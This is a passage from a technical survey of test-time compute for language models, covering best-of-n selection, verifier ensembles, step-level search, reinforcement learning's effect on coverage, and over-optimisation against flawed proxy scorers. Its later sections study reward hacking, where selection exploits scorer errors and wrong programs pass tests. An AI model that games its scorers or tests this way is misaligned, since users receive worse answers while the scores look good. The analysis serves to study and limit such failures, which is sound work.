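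Coverage figures like these count correct final answers, even when the reasoning behind them is faulty. Yue and Qu asked GPT-5.4 to check the reasoning behind 195 correct answers without telling it which answers were correct. It judged that the given facts supported the reasoning in 12 cases, and rejected the reasoning in 181. It may have been too strict, since about 12% of its rejections involved facts that the written problem didn't fully settle. Still, coverage is probably much lower for a user who needs a valid derivation than for one who needs only the final answer.

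### Why voting reaches a ceiling

As the number of samples grows, a majority vote settles on the base model's most common answer. If that answer is wrong, drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to return it. Bay and Yearick use the term "modal ceiling" for the share of prompts whose most common answer is correct.

*TRACE* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers, which have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Only the first is correct, so a single sample is right 20% of the time. With three samples, coverage rises to 49%, but a vote with random tie-breaking is right only 16% of the time. As the number of samples increases, coverage approaches 100% and the vote's accuracy approaches zero.

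The correct answer can win a vote without a majority if the wrong answers are scattered. Given enough samples, an answer with a probability of 30% beats ten wrong answers with 7% each. Bay and Yearick saw this effect when they analysed 256 answers from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to each of 500 MATH problems. Coverage reached 88%, while the vote levelled off at about 45% after roughly 64 samples. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so over half of the vote's successes came from problems that the model usually got wrong.

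### Why verifiers miss rare answers

Best-of-n with a learned scorer isn't limited to the most common answer among the samples. It can return a rare good answer, but only if that answer outscores every bad one.

Suppose a verifier prefers a random correct answer to a random wrong one 90% of the time, and that the scores of correct and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal variance. A single correct answer gets the top score 53% of the time in a pool of 16, but only 9% of the time in a pool of 1,000. The verifier is equally accurate on pairs in both cases, but the larger pool contains more wrong answers that might score well.

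Yue and Qu's results show how hard it is to select the correct answer when few samples contain it. The table groups their problems by how many of the 16 samples contained the correct answer.

| Appearances of the correct answer | Accuracy of top score | Accuracy of score-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 14.8% | 4.9% |
| Twice | 26.6% | 13.5% |
| Three or more times | 67.7% | 75.6% |

When only one sample was correct, choosing the top-scored sample did better than the 6.25% expected from a random choice, but still failed most of the time. The weighted vote did even worse, because the correct answer's single score must exceed the combined scores of a repeated wrong answer. Problems that get a correct answer only at a larger n tend to have few correct samples, which helps explain why doubling the number of samples barely improved selection.

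These groups also differ in difficulty, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. For 75 problems that changed groups between training runs, the weighted vote was 24.7 percentage points more accurate when the correct answer appeared at least three times. This comparison reduces the effect of difficulty but doesn't remove it, because the answers also changed between runs.

### Combining weak verifiers

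Several imperfect verifiers can recover much of the coverage that one misses, provided the better ones count for more. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, built a system called Weaver that estimates how reliable each verifier is with very few labelled answers. It works in four steps:

1. Run many reward models and language-model judges on every answer.
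2. Convert their scores into votes to accept or reject, and drop verifiers that carry little information.
3. Estimate how often each remaining verifier accepts correct and incorrect answers, using how often the verifiers agree.
4. Combine the votes into a probability that each answer is correct, and return the answer with the highest probability.

Agreement carries information about accuracy if the verifiers make their mistakes independently. For verifiers i and j, the chance that both accept an answer is then

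P(both accept) = P(correct) × aᵢaⱼ + P(wrong) × bᵢbⱼ

where a is a verifier's chance of accepting a correct answer and b its chance of accepting a wrong one. The votes reveal the left-hand side for every pair. Weaver estimates the overall share of correct answers from labels on about 1% of the questions, then finds values of a and b that fit all the pairs as closely as possible.

For example, suppose 30% of answers are correct. Verifier X accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, while verifier Y accepts 60% and 50%. If only X accepts an answer, the odds that it is correct are

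(0.3/0.7) × (0.9/0.2) × (0.4/0.5) = 1.54

which is a probability of 61%. If only Y accepts it, the probability is 6%. An unweighted count would give both answers one vote.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver on 500 MATH problems and three sets of multiple-choice questions, using 33 verifiers and 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B.

| Selection method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
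|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
| Equal-weight average of ten reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| Coverage | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

On average, Weaver closed 79% of the gap between majority voting and coverage. The equal-weight average did worse than majority voting, even though its ten models ranked highest on a standard test of reward models. Coverage on multiple-choice questions includes lucky guesses, which may account for part of the remaining gap.

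Running so many verifiers takes a lot of compute, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a separate 400-million-parameter model for each task to predict Weaver's combined scores. These models kept about 98% of Weaver's performance and cut the compute for scoring by up to 99.97%. Weaver was still less effective on very hard competition problems with few correct answers in the pool, and adding verifiers helped less when they shared biases.

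### How filtering during decoding changes coverage

Filtering can reach good answers that independent samples rarely contain, because it builds on good openings instead of starting each answer from scratch. A simple calculation compares this gain with the loss from dropping good openings.

Suppose an answer needs five correct steps, and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. A complete sample is correct with probability 0.3⁵ = 0.24%. Filtering during decoding can instead sample several versions of each step and keep one. Within each row of the table, all three methods use the same amount of base-model text. The last column assumes that when at least one version of a step is correct, the scorer keeps a correct one 80% of the time.

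| Text written, in full answers | Independent samples | Filter with a perfect scorer | Filter with an 80% scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0% | 25% | 8.3% |
| 400 | 62% | over 99.9% | 33% |

When little text is generated, even the imperfect filter is more likely to succeed than independent sampling. However much text is generated, the filter's chance of success never exceeds 0.8⁵ = 33%, because sampling more versions of a step doesn't correct the scorer's mistakes. Independent sampling has no such limit, although it still needs a scorer to choose the final answer.

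Keeping several openings makes the search less likely to lose every good one, but doesn't rule it out. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, point out that a search that keeps only one opening fails if a single bad opening outscores all the good ones. A search that keeps w openings loses every good one only if at least w bad openings outscore them all.

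Yu, Li and Wang (2025) measured both effects in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* by comparing the coverage of step-level beam search with that of independent sampling on MATH problems at five levels of difficulty. The table gives the difference in percentage points for DeepSeekMath 7B. Positive numbers mean that beam search had higher coverage.

| Scorer and number of finished answers | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
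|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix scorer, 1 answer | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Prefix scorer, 32 answers | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| Process reward model, 1 answer | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| Process reward model, 32 answers | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

Beam search was ahead at every difficulty level when each method produced one answer, but behind at all of them when each produced 32. The comparison favoured beam search, which generated far more text because it wrote eight candidate steps for every one it kept. With 32 answers, it was generally further behind on harder problems, where a method that finds rare solutions would be most useful.

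To find out why searches failed, Yu, Li and Wang had the base model complete each opening several times and counted an opening as viable if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches with a prefix scorer, the search had dropped every viable opening at some step. In the rest, the base model had produced no viable opening at some step. These shares are approximate because an opening that only occasionally leads to the right answer may not do so in a few completions, and is then counted as not viable.

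### Reinforcement learning can narrow the samples

Coverage also depends on how the developer trained the base model. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that earn a reward, which usually makes a single answer more accurate. But it can also remove rare correct answers that would have appeared among many samples. Similarly, Cobbe and colleagues found that coverage fell when they trained their model for too long.

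In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics, using a program to check the answers. The table gives the model's coverage on separate test problems, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | 1 sample | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.2% | 22.4% | 39.2% | 57.8% | 69.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 25.1% | 36.8% | 49.6% | 60.8% | 68.3% |
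| With protection for rarely solved prompts | 29.0% | 42.9% | 58.0% | 67.9% | 73.0% |

The trained model had higher coverage than the original with up to 64 samples, but 0.8 points lower with 256. That overall loss is about as large as the variation between training runs, but the loss was much larger on some prompts. In a separate test, Zhou looked at prompts that the original model solved less than 10% of the time but had a more than 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts. Coverage on these fell by 39 points. For best-of-16, a developer would still do better with the trained model.

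Zhou's explanation is that training, which compares the rewards of eight sampled answers at a time, rarely samples correct answers to these prompts. If a prompt has a 1% success rate, 92% of its groups contain no correct answer and so give no direct signal about what to reinforce. Updates from other prompts still change the model and can make the rare correct answer disappear. The pattern of losses in the experiments fits this explanation, but the experiments don't track the process during training.

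To protect these prompts, Zhou sampled eight answers to each from the original model. If none was correct, Zhou penalised changes from the original model's behaviour on that prompt instead of applying the usual reward. This improved coverage at every sample size in the table. The results come from only one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

### Using good attempts as examples

Independent samples all come from the same distribution, regardless of how earlier samples scored. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, Yu, Di and colleagues (2025) add each answer whose score passes a threshold to the prompt before sampling again. After n samples, their program returns the answer with the highest score.

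Best-of-n is provably suboptimal under a particular model of how language models work. In this model, the training text comes from several sources, such as writers with different styles, and each training example contains several answers from one source. Without information about which source to imitate, the language model starts with a mixture of them. Answers placed in the context are evidence about the source.

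For example, suppose the best source makes up 10% of the mixture and answers correctly 20% of the time, while the others do so 1% of the time. An independent sample is then correct with probability

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 2.9%

Now suppose the program keeps an incorrect answer that scores well, and the best source is 20 times as likely as the others to produce such an answer. By Bayes' rule, that source's share of the mixture rises from 10% to 69%, and the next sample is correct with probability 14%. After a second such answer, the probability is almost 20%. No context can raise it above 20%, because the model can do no better than imitate the best source. With best-of-n, each sample's chance of being correct stays at 2.9%, so a 95% chance of success takes 102 samples, compared with 14 at a success rate of 20%.

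The proof assumes that the language model has learned this mixture exactly, that every answer above the threshold is clearly more likely under the best source, and that the reward correctly measures quality. If the scorer is flawed, the program could feed the scorer's mistakes back into the prompt and make them more common. Even under these assumptions, the proof guarantees an improvement only on prompts where best-of-n would need many samples. (The proof's "coverage coefficient" is different from coverage as defined here.)

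In tests with two small Qwen3 models on five benchmarks, Yu, Di and colleagues' method was more accurate overall than best-of-n with the same number of samples. Its advantage lasted or grew with more samples on two benchmarks, while the other methods gradually caught up on the other three. With the 4-billion-parameter model on MATH500, thresholds from 0.93 to 0.97 worked about equally well, but 0.90 let in too many poor answers and 0.99 rejected too many good ones. These tests measured the accuracy of the returned answer, so they don't show directly how much coverage changed. The samples also have to be generated one after another, so the method loses best-of-n's advantage in waiting time.

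### Agents that share findings

When the candidates are long working sessions, parallel attempts can exchange information before they finish. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, compared teams of communicating agents with the same number of agents working independently. Teammates shared a log of results and failures. Each agent had to start with a different approach and could adopt a teammate's only after seeing a clearly better result.

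The table gives the average chance that at least one Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent finished a game, across 25 games from ARC-AGI-3. In these games, an agent must work out the rules by playing.

| Agents | Independent | Communicating | Independent agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

The gains came from a few games, since five-agent teams finished only four of the 25 at least once. In one of these four, none of 64 independent attempts succeeded, but teams of five succeeded in 65% of their trials. Luck is unlikely to explain this difference, because even if a single agent's success rate were as high as 4.6%, which would produce 64 straight failures only 5% of the time, at least one of five independent agents would succeed in only 21% of trials.

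Teams of communicating agents used nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of independent agents. Matching a team of three by adding more independent agents took 3.8 times as many tokens as the team used, and matching a team of five took 4.9 times as many. But independent agents did better on small budgets, because communication used up part of the budget before it produced any benefit.

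Park and colleagues suggest that communication works when agents can check which findings represent progress. In ARC-AGI-3, agents can tell that an approach works when it clears a level. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where such feedback is less reliable, two communicating agents did better than one agent but no better than two working independently.

*Ask on Demand* (2026) found that letting agents share findings by asking one another specific questions need not reduce how much they explore as a group. On a simulated shopping site, these agents together examined more distinct products than independent agents did, although their searches overlapped slightly more.

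Letting agents communicate doesn't keep them improving indefinitely, though. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), teams of four that spent the same amount as independent agents were 13% ahead on one optimisation problem and slightly behind on another, but the teams' progress still flattened as their sessions grew longer. In one test, letting each agent in a team make 30 more proposals improved the result by only 1.4%.

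## Why true quality falls when selection is pushed too far

Drawing more samples never lowers coverage, but through over-optimisation it can lower the chance that the returned completion is good.

### A worked example

Suppose 20% of the completions for a prompt are correct. Another 0.5% are wrong but outscore everything else, perhaps because their working looks unusually neat. The remaining 79.5% are wrong and all score below the correct ones.

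Best-of-n returns a correct answer if the sample has at least one correct completion and none of the misleading 0.5%. The chance of drawing no misleading completion is 0.995ⁿ. Subtracting the chance that all n completions come from the 79.5% gives

accuracy = 0.995ⁿ − 0.795ⁿ

| n | Coverage | Chance that the sample has a misleading completion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.5% | 20% |
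| 4 | 59% | 2% | 58% |
| 17 | 98% | 8% | 90% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 39% | 61% |
| 400 | over 99.99% | 87% | 13% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 99% | 0.7% |

Accuracy peaks at n = 17. At n = 400, best-of-n does worse than returning a single completion, even though the sample almost certainly contains dozens of correct ones. Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy fall much less when they ranked more than 400 solutions per problem.

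The scorer in this example would do very well on an ordinary test, since it ranks a random correct completion above a random wrong one 99.4% of the time. If the misleading completions are ten times rarer, accuracy peaks only slightly later, at 27 samples instead of 17, but the peak is 98%. Accuracy then falls to 61% at 1,000 samples instead of 100.

### Only the top of the ranking matters

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. As before, let u be the share of the base model's output that scores no higher than a given completion. Let Q(u) be the probability that a completion at that rank is correct. The best of n samples has density n·u^(n−1), so

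accuracy = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du

In the example, Q is 1 between 0.795 and 0.995 and 0 elsewhere, and the integral gives the formula above. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) use this expression to work out when accuracy can fall. As n grows, the weight n·u^(n−1) shifts towards u = 1. With n = 64, half of the returned completions come from the highest-scoring 1.1% of the base model's output, so an average over all completions is weak evidence about the ones users receive.

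An extra sample changes the result only if it outscores the current best, so its value depends mainly on how Q changes near u = 1 − 1/n. Gui and colleagues prove that accuracy, as a function of n, can't have more turning points than Q. More samples never lower accuracy if Q never falls, and accuracy has at most one peak if Q rises and then falls.

They also show how long a flaw can stay hidden. Changing Q only in the top share δ of completions changes accuracy by at most

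1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ

If a flaw in the verifier affects only the top 0.01% of samples by score, it can lower accuracy by about 1 percentage point at n = 100 and 63 points at n = 10,000. So a developer who sees accuracy rise steadily up to n = 100 can't conclude that it will keep rising.

### Which errors reverse the gain

Suppose each score is the completion's true quality plus an error that is independent of that quality. A very high score can come from high quality or from a large error. Whether stronger selection keeps improving true quality depends on which is more likely among the highest-scoring completions.

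If quality and error both follow normal distributions, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the expected quality at a given score is

average quality + (score − average score) × quality variance / (quality variance + error variance)

When true quality and verifier error have equal variance, half of any lead in score reflects higher true quality, on average. The best of 16 completions averages 1.25 standard deviations above the mean in true quality, the best of 1,000 averages 2.29 and the best of 10,000 averages 2.72. Each further gain takes many more samples, but average true quality never falls.

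Other kinds of error behave differently. The next table shows the probability that a completion with a given score is correct. It assumes that 20% of completions are correct and that each completion's score is 1 if it is correct or 0 if it is wrong, plus an error.

| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 40% | 38% |
| 5 | 96% | 40% | 28% |
| 10 | 99.97% | 40% | 24% |
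| 100 | over 99.99% | 40% | 20% |

A wrong completion needs an error of 10 to score 10, while a correct one needs only 9. Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so a completion that scores 10 is almost certainly correct. Under a Laplace distribution, the ratio is 2.7 however high the score is. The Cauchy distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are relatively common. Errors of 9 and 10 are then almost equally likely, so the score is only weak evidence of whether the answer is right.

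Gui and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds whenever quality has an upper limit. As n grows, the quality of best-of-n approaches the best possible if errors are normally distributed, and levels off above the base model's average if they follow a Laplace distribution. With heavy-tailed errors, quality eventually returns to that average.

True quality can fall back very slowly as the number of samples grows. In their simulations with up to 512 samples, quality clearly fell when the errors had the heaviest tails, whatever the correlation between score and quality. When the error distribution was much closer to normal, quality was still rising at 512 samples, although the theory implies that it must eventually fall.

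Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, reach a similar conclusion for quality without an upper limit. They consider a threshold filter, which accepts any output that scores above a cut-off, as the cut-off rises indefinitely. If the errors have tails sufficiently heavier than those of true quality, the accepted outputs end up no better than average. If the errors have light enough tails, expected quality grows without limit.

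To test whether real scorers have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues used Starling, a 7-billion-parameter scorer, to rate 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed. An automated search for high-scoring token sequences found only sequences with modest scores, in text that the Llama model would almost never generate. These results make heavy-tailed errors less likely for Starling, but the experiment measured only the scores, and the errors could be distributed differently.

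These results also assume that the size of an error is independent of the quality of the text, which Kwa and colleagues say seems not to hold in practice. With independent heavy-tailed errors, the quality of best-of-n output falls only to the base model's average, which would be 20% accuracy in the worked example. Accuracy in that example falls to zero instead because the large errors all occur on wrong completions.

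### When wrong answers have more variable scores

Even normally distributed errors can reverse the gain if they are larger for wrong answers than for correct ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct completion and the highest-scoring wrong one, and analyses it with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample.

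The start and the end of the accuracy curve depend on different properties of the scorer. Let p be the chance that one completion is correct, and a the chance that a random correct completion outscores a random wrong one. With two samples, accuracy is

p² + 2p(1 − p)a

which exceeds p whenever a is above one half. So the second sample helps if the scorer ranks more than half of such pairs correctly. For very large n, only the extreme scores matter. Combining the two conditions gives four patterns.

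| Scorer ranks most pairs correctly | Highest scores go to | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct answers | Usually rises steadily |
| No | Correct answers | Falls at first, then recovers |
| Yes | Wrong answers | Rises at first, then falls |
| No | Wrong answers | Usually falls steadily |

With normally distributed scores, the rise and fall occurs when correct answers have the higher average score but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly

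mean + standard deviation × √(2 ln n)

so the larger standard deviation eventually makes up for the lower mean. Writing μ for a mean, σ for a standard deviation, and c and w for correct and wrong answers, the two maxima are equal at about

n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

Suppose correct answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1 and average 2 points higher than wrong answers' scores. If the wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 2, the formula gives about 7 samples. If their standard deviation is 1.5, it gives about 3,000, and if it is 1.2, the result has 22 digits. A scorer can therefore meet the condition for an eventual fall in true quality without causing one at any number of samples a developer could realistically draw.

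The formula is a rough guide. It ignores the share of completions that are correct. It also marks the point where the best wrong answer catches up, which isn't exactly where accuracy peaks. Real scores are only approximately normal, too. For one scorer from the Skywork series, a normal distribution passed a standard goodness-of-fit test for correct answers in 45% of cases and for wrong answers in 23%.

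Yano and colleagues show that even when correct answers get the highest scores, accuracy approaches 100% more slowly than coverage does. If scores are normally distributed, the chance of selecting a wrong answer shrinks roughly as a power of n rather than exponentially.

### Measuring the fall with a gold scorer

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure over-optimisation systematically. Human ratings would have been too expensive for the number of comparisons they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" scorer instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of completions. They trained smaller proxy scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then selected completions with a proxy scorer and rated the selected completions with the gold scorer.

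Averaged over many prompts, the gold score of best-of-n closely followed

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and R is the gain over the base model's average. The constants α and β depend on the proxy scorer. The first term gives the early gain, and the second reduces it as selection moves further from the base model. Setting the slope α − 2βd to zero puts the peak at

d = α/(2β)

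where the gain is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the gain is back to zero.

Because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, a small change in β greatly changes the number of samples at which true quality peaks. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 147 samples. Lowering β to 0.2 moves the peak to about 1,400 samples but raises the maximum gain only from 1 to 1.25.

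Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results with up to 1,000 samples, then tested it with up to 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for it than a good fit to the original data.

Larger proxy scorers had smaller values of β, so selection could go further before quality fell. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, scorers of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

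The size of the base model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because its answers were better to begin with. But quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same, so a stronger base model didn't make the scorer's flaws less harmful.

Gao and colleagues also trained the base model against the same proxy scorers with reinforcement learning. The gold score again rose and then fell, this time following

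R = d(α − β ln d)

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to over-optimise them. The results were more alike when the methods were compared at the same proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in true quality. The paper concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimise. This probably applies to comparisons between best-of-n and filtering too, because a method can increase KL divergence by changing the text in ways that don't affect its score.

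Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold scores to selection moving outside the range of text on which the proxy scorer was trained. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data. A scorer that learns this rule will still give longer answers higher scores after extra length stops helping. Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, since they never reverse the gain from selection.

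The trend appears only in averages. The table shows the answers that a small proxy scorer selected for one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling reply about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
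| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-10 selected the right answer, but every larger sample selected a wrong one. The pothole answer received the highest gold score, so the gold scorer is also sometimes wrong. The experiment measures only how far a proxy scorer departs from the gold scorer used to train it. Real over-optimisation could be worse because the experiment leaves out any difference between the gold scorer and what people want.

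### Tests that wrong answers can pass

A pass/fail check has no highest scores to exploit, but it still limits what sampling can achieve. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied programs that keep sampling code until an attempt passes a set of tests.

Suppose 20% of a model's attempts at a task are correct and pass the verifier, while another 5% are wrong but pass. A program that returns the first passing attempt will be correct at most 80% of the time, however many attempts it makes, because only 80% of passing attempts are correct. A stronger model that gets the task right 85% of the time on its first attempt would always be more accurate.

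To measure this limit, Stroebl and colleagues used two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They accepted attempts that passed the original tests, then used a much more thorough set to check which of those were correct. Weaker models produced wrong programs that passed the original tests more often than stronger models did. For several of the weaker models, even unlimited resampling could not match a single attempt from GPT-4o. The wrong programs that passed were also less readable than correct ones, and for example broke the requested naming conventions more often.

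On a single task, extra attempts raise accuracy towards its limit, but they can do harm when a wrong answer is worse than no answer, as with code that contains a security flaw. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and no answer scores 0. Half the tasks are easy, with 60% of attempts correct and 1% wrong but passing. The other half are hard, with 1% correct and 2% wrong but passing.

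| Maximum attempts | Tasks with a correct answer | Tasks with a wrong answer | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.5% | 1.5% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 47.7% | 3.7% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 51.1% | 5.5% | 0.29 |
| 20 | 56.8% | 16.0% | −0.07 |

The program soon finishes the easy tasks, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones, where two thirds of the answers that pass are wrong. The share of correct answers keeps rising, but after three attempts the harm from additional wrong answers outweighs the benefit of additional correct ones.

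Stroebl and colleagues found the same effect on HumanEval. When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models compared. Across their experiments, the best limit was often below ten, even when they ignored the computation used. When the penalty was high enough, it was best to make no attempts.

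These low numbers depend on how heavily wrong answers are penalised. If there is no penalty, more attempts remain worthwhile until accuracy stops improving. The best number of attempts also varied between models. Wrong answers became much more common as attempts increased for Llama 3.1 70B, but they rose only gradually for the Code Llama models, so the best number could be far higher.

People wrote the tests used in these experiments, and the tests never rejected a correct program. A learned verifier that accepts or rejects answers is limited in the same way, by the share of its accepted answers that are correct.

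### Right answers with faulty reasoning

In mathematics, researchers usually judge a solution by its final answer, which is itself a proxy for whether the reasoning is valid. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read the working behind correct answers. The readers rejected a solution if it left out essential steps, made a logical or arithmetical error, or misunderstood a concept, but they could ignore slips that did not affect the result.

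Accuracy under both standards generally rose with the number of samples, with no downturn, but a gap between the two remained at every sample size. The gap appeared with best-of-n and with tree searches that filtered individual steps, so checking steps during decoding did not remove it.

Correct answers were more likely to have faulty reasoning when the problems were harder. On AIME, the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning was also higher for general-purpose models than for models trained on mathematics. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model had a lower share than Llama 3.1 70B, which more often skipped steps or reasoned illogically.

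Coverage fell more than best-of-n accuracy when people checked the working rather than just the final answer. Judged by final answers, the share of problems with at least one correct sample was much higher than best-of-n accuracy, but many of the extra solutions had faulty reasoning. Checking the working made this gap considerably smaller. A better scorer would therefore gain less than the usual coverage figures suggest, at least for users who need valid working. Yue and Qu's geometry results suggest the same. Wang and colleagues relied on human readers because the language models they tried, including GPT-4o, were not good at spotting these errors.

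### How often quality falls in practice

True quality can fall with any flawed scorer, but experiments with real scorers suggest that this is uncommon at moderate n. Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned scorers on five tasks, with 32 completions per prompt. In 59 of the 65 scorer-task combinations, the top eighth of completions by score were correct at least as often as completions overall. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a set of Python tasks.

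Only one of the six, Eurus-RM-7B, showed a clear rise followed by a fall. Accuracy peaked at two samples and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. Selection with three others did harm from the start, lowering accuracy relative to a single completion by 16.5 points with Starling-7B, 17.1 with InternLM2-7B and 7.6 with Nemotron-340B, so a large scorer isn't necessarily safe. Because the experiment used only 32 completions per prompt, it can't rule out later falls for the other 59.

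The worked example showed that a scorer can rank almost every pair correctly and still fail on the highest-scoring completions. In these experiments, however, ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a lower n would help almost as well as a direct measurement of those completions did. Ranking accuracy scored 0.972 and the direct measurement scored 0.983, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

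The way text is presented to the scorer can also make quality fall. In another experiment, Gui and colleagues kept the same 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems and changed only the scorer's input. When the Tulu-3 scorer received both question and answer, accuracy peaked at 64 samples, with no statistically reliable fall afterwards. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at four samples and then fell by 6 points. Leaving out the question but keeping the usual chat format produced no reliable fall, so the change of format in the answer-only input may have been partly responsible for the 6-point drop. With a second scorer, from the Skywork series, accuracy kept improving even when the scorer received only the answers.

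With much larger samples, accuracy commonly falls on individual problems, but these falls don't necessarily lower the overall average. Yano and colleagues scored the 10,000 answers per problem that Brown and colleagues had collected. In 71% of cases, correct answers had the higher average score, but wrong answers had the larger spread of scores. If scores are normally distributed, accuracy eventually falls under this condition. Yet average accuracy over all problems rose by 2.8 to 6.0 points between 32 and 8,192 samples for each of the four scorers in their full results.

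Average accuracy can rise even when accuracy on some problems falls sharply. With the smallest Skywork scorer, overall accuracy rose from 32.6% to 37.3%, but it fell from 15.8% to 3.7% on the problems where over-optimisation was identified. On many of the other problems that met the condition, the fall may occur only beyond 8,192 samples, because the point at which it occurs is so sensitive to the difference in spread.

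Results in robot control are similarly mixed. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short movement sequences, and a verifier chose one by predicting progress and safety. The verifier was a physics simulator rather than a learned scorer, so the experimenters could deliberately add errors, either by randomly shifting the predicted positions of objects or by making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

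The table gives results for all 60 test cases, averaged over the three kinds of error.

| Verifier | Candidates | Tasks completed safely | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| With errors | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Without errors | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Selection with a flawed verifier still helped on average. It achieved about half of the possible improvement in safe completion, but only a fifth of the possible reduction in violations.

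Results did get worse on some groups of tasks. In one group with simulated people nearby, and a verifier that overestimated the arm's response, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, while violations rose from 10% to 18%. The fall also appeared when the experimenters included more runs. But they picked out this group after seeing the results, so it shows that such falls can happen but not how common they are. Khattar and colleagues report averages over groups and a few individual tasks, but not how many of the 60 cases got worse.

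To see how the errors led to unsafe choices, they applied a stricter rule to saved decisions, one that considered only movements the verifier predicted to be safe. With randomly shifted object positions, unsafe choices still rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. Part of this increase may come from 268 decisions that the count for five candidates leaves out because the verifier predicted that none of the five was safe. The rest fits the explanation for language models that a larger set of candidates is more likely to include one that the verifier wrongly rates as both safe and effective.

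## What goes wrong when unfinished text is scored

Filtering during decoding relies on scores for unfinished text, which could still lead to a good or bad answer. These scores are harder to learn than scores for finished answers, and one early scoring mistake can permanently remove good answers.

### Scorers trained only on whole answers

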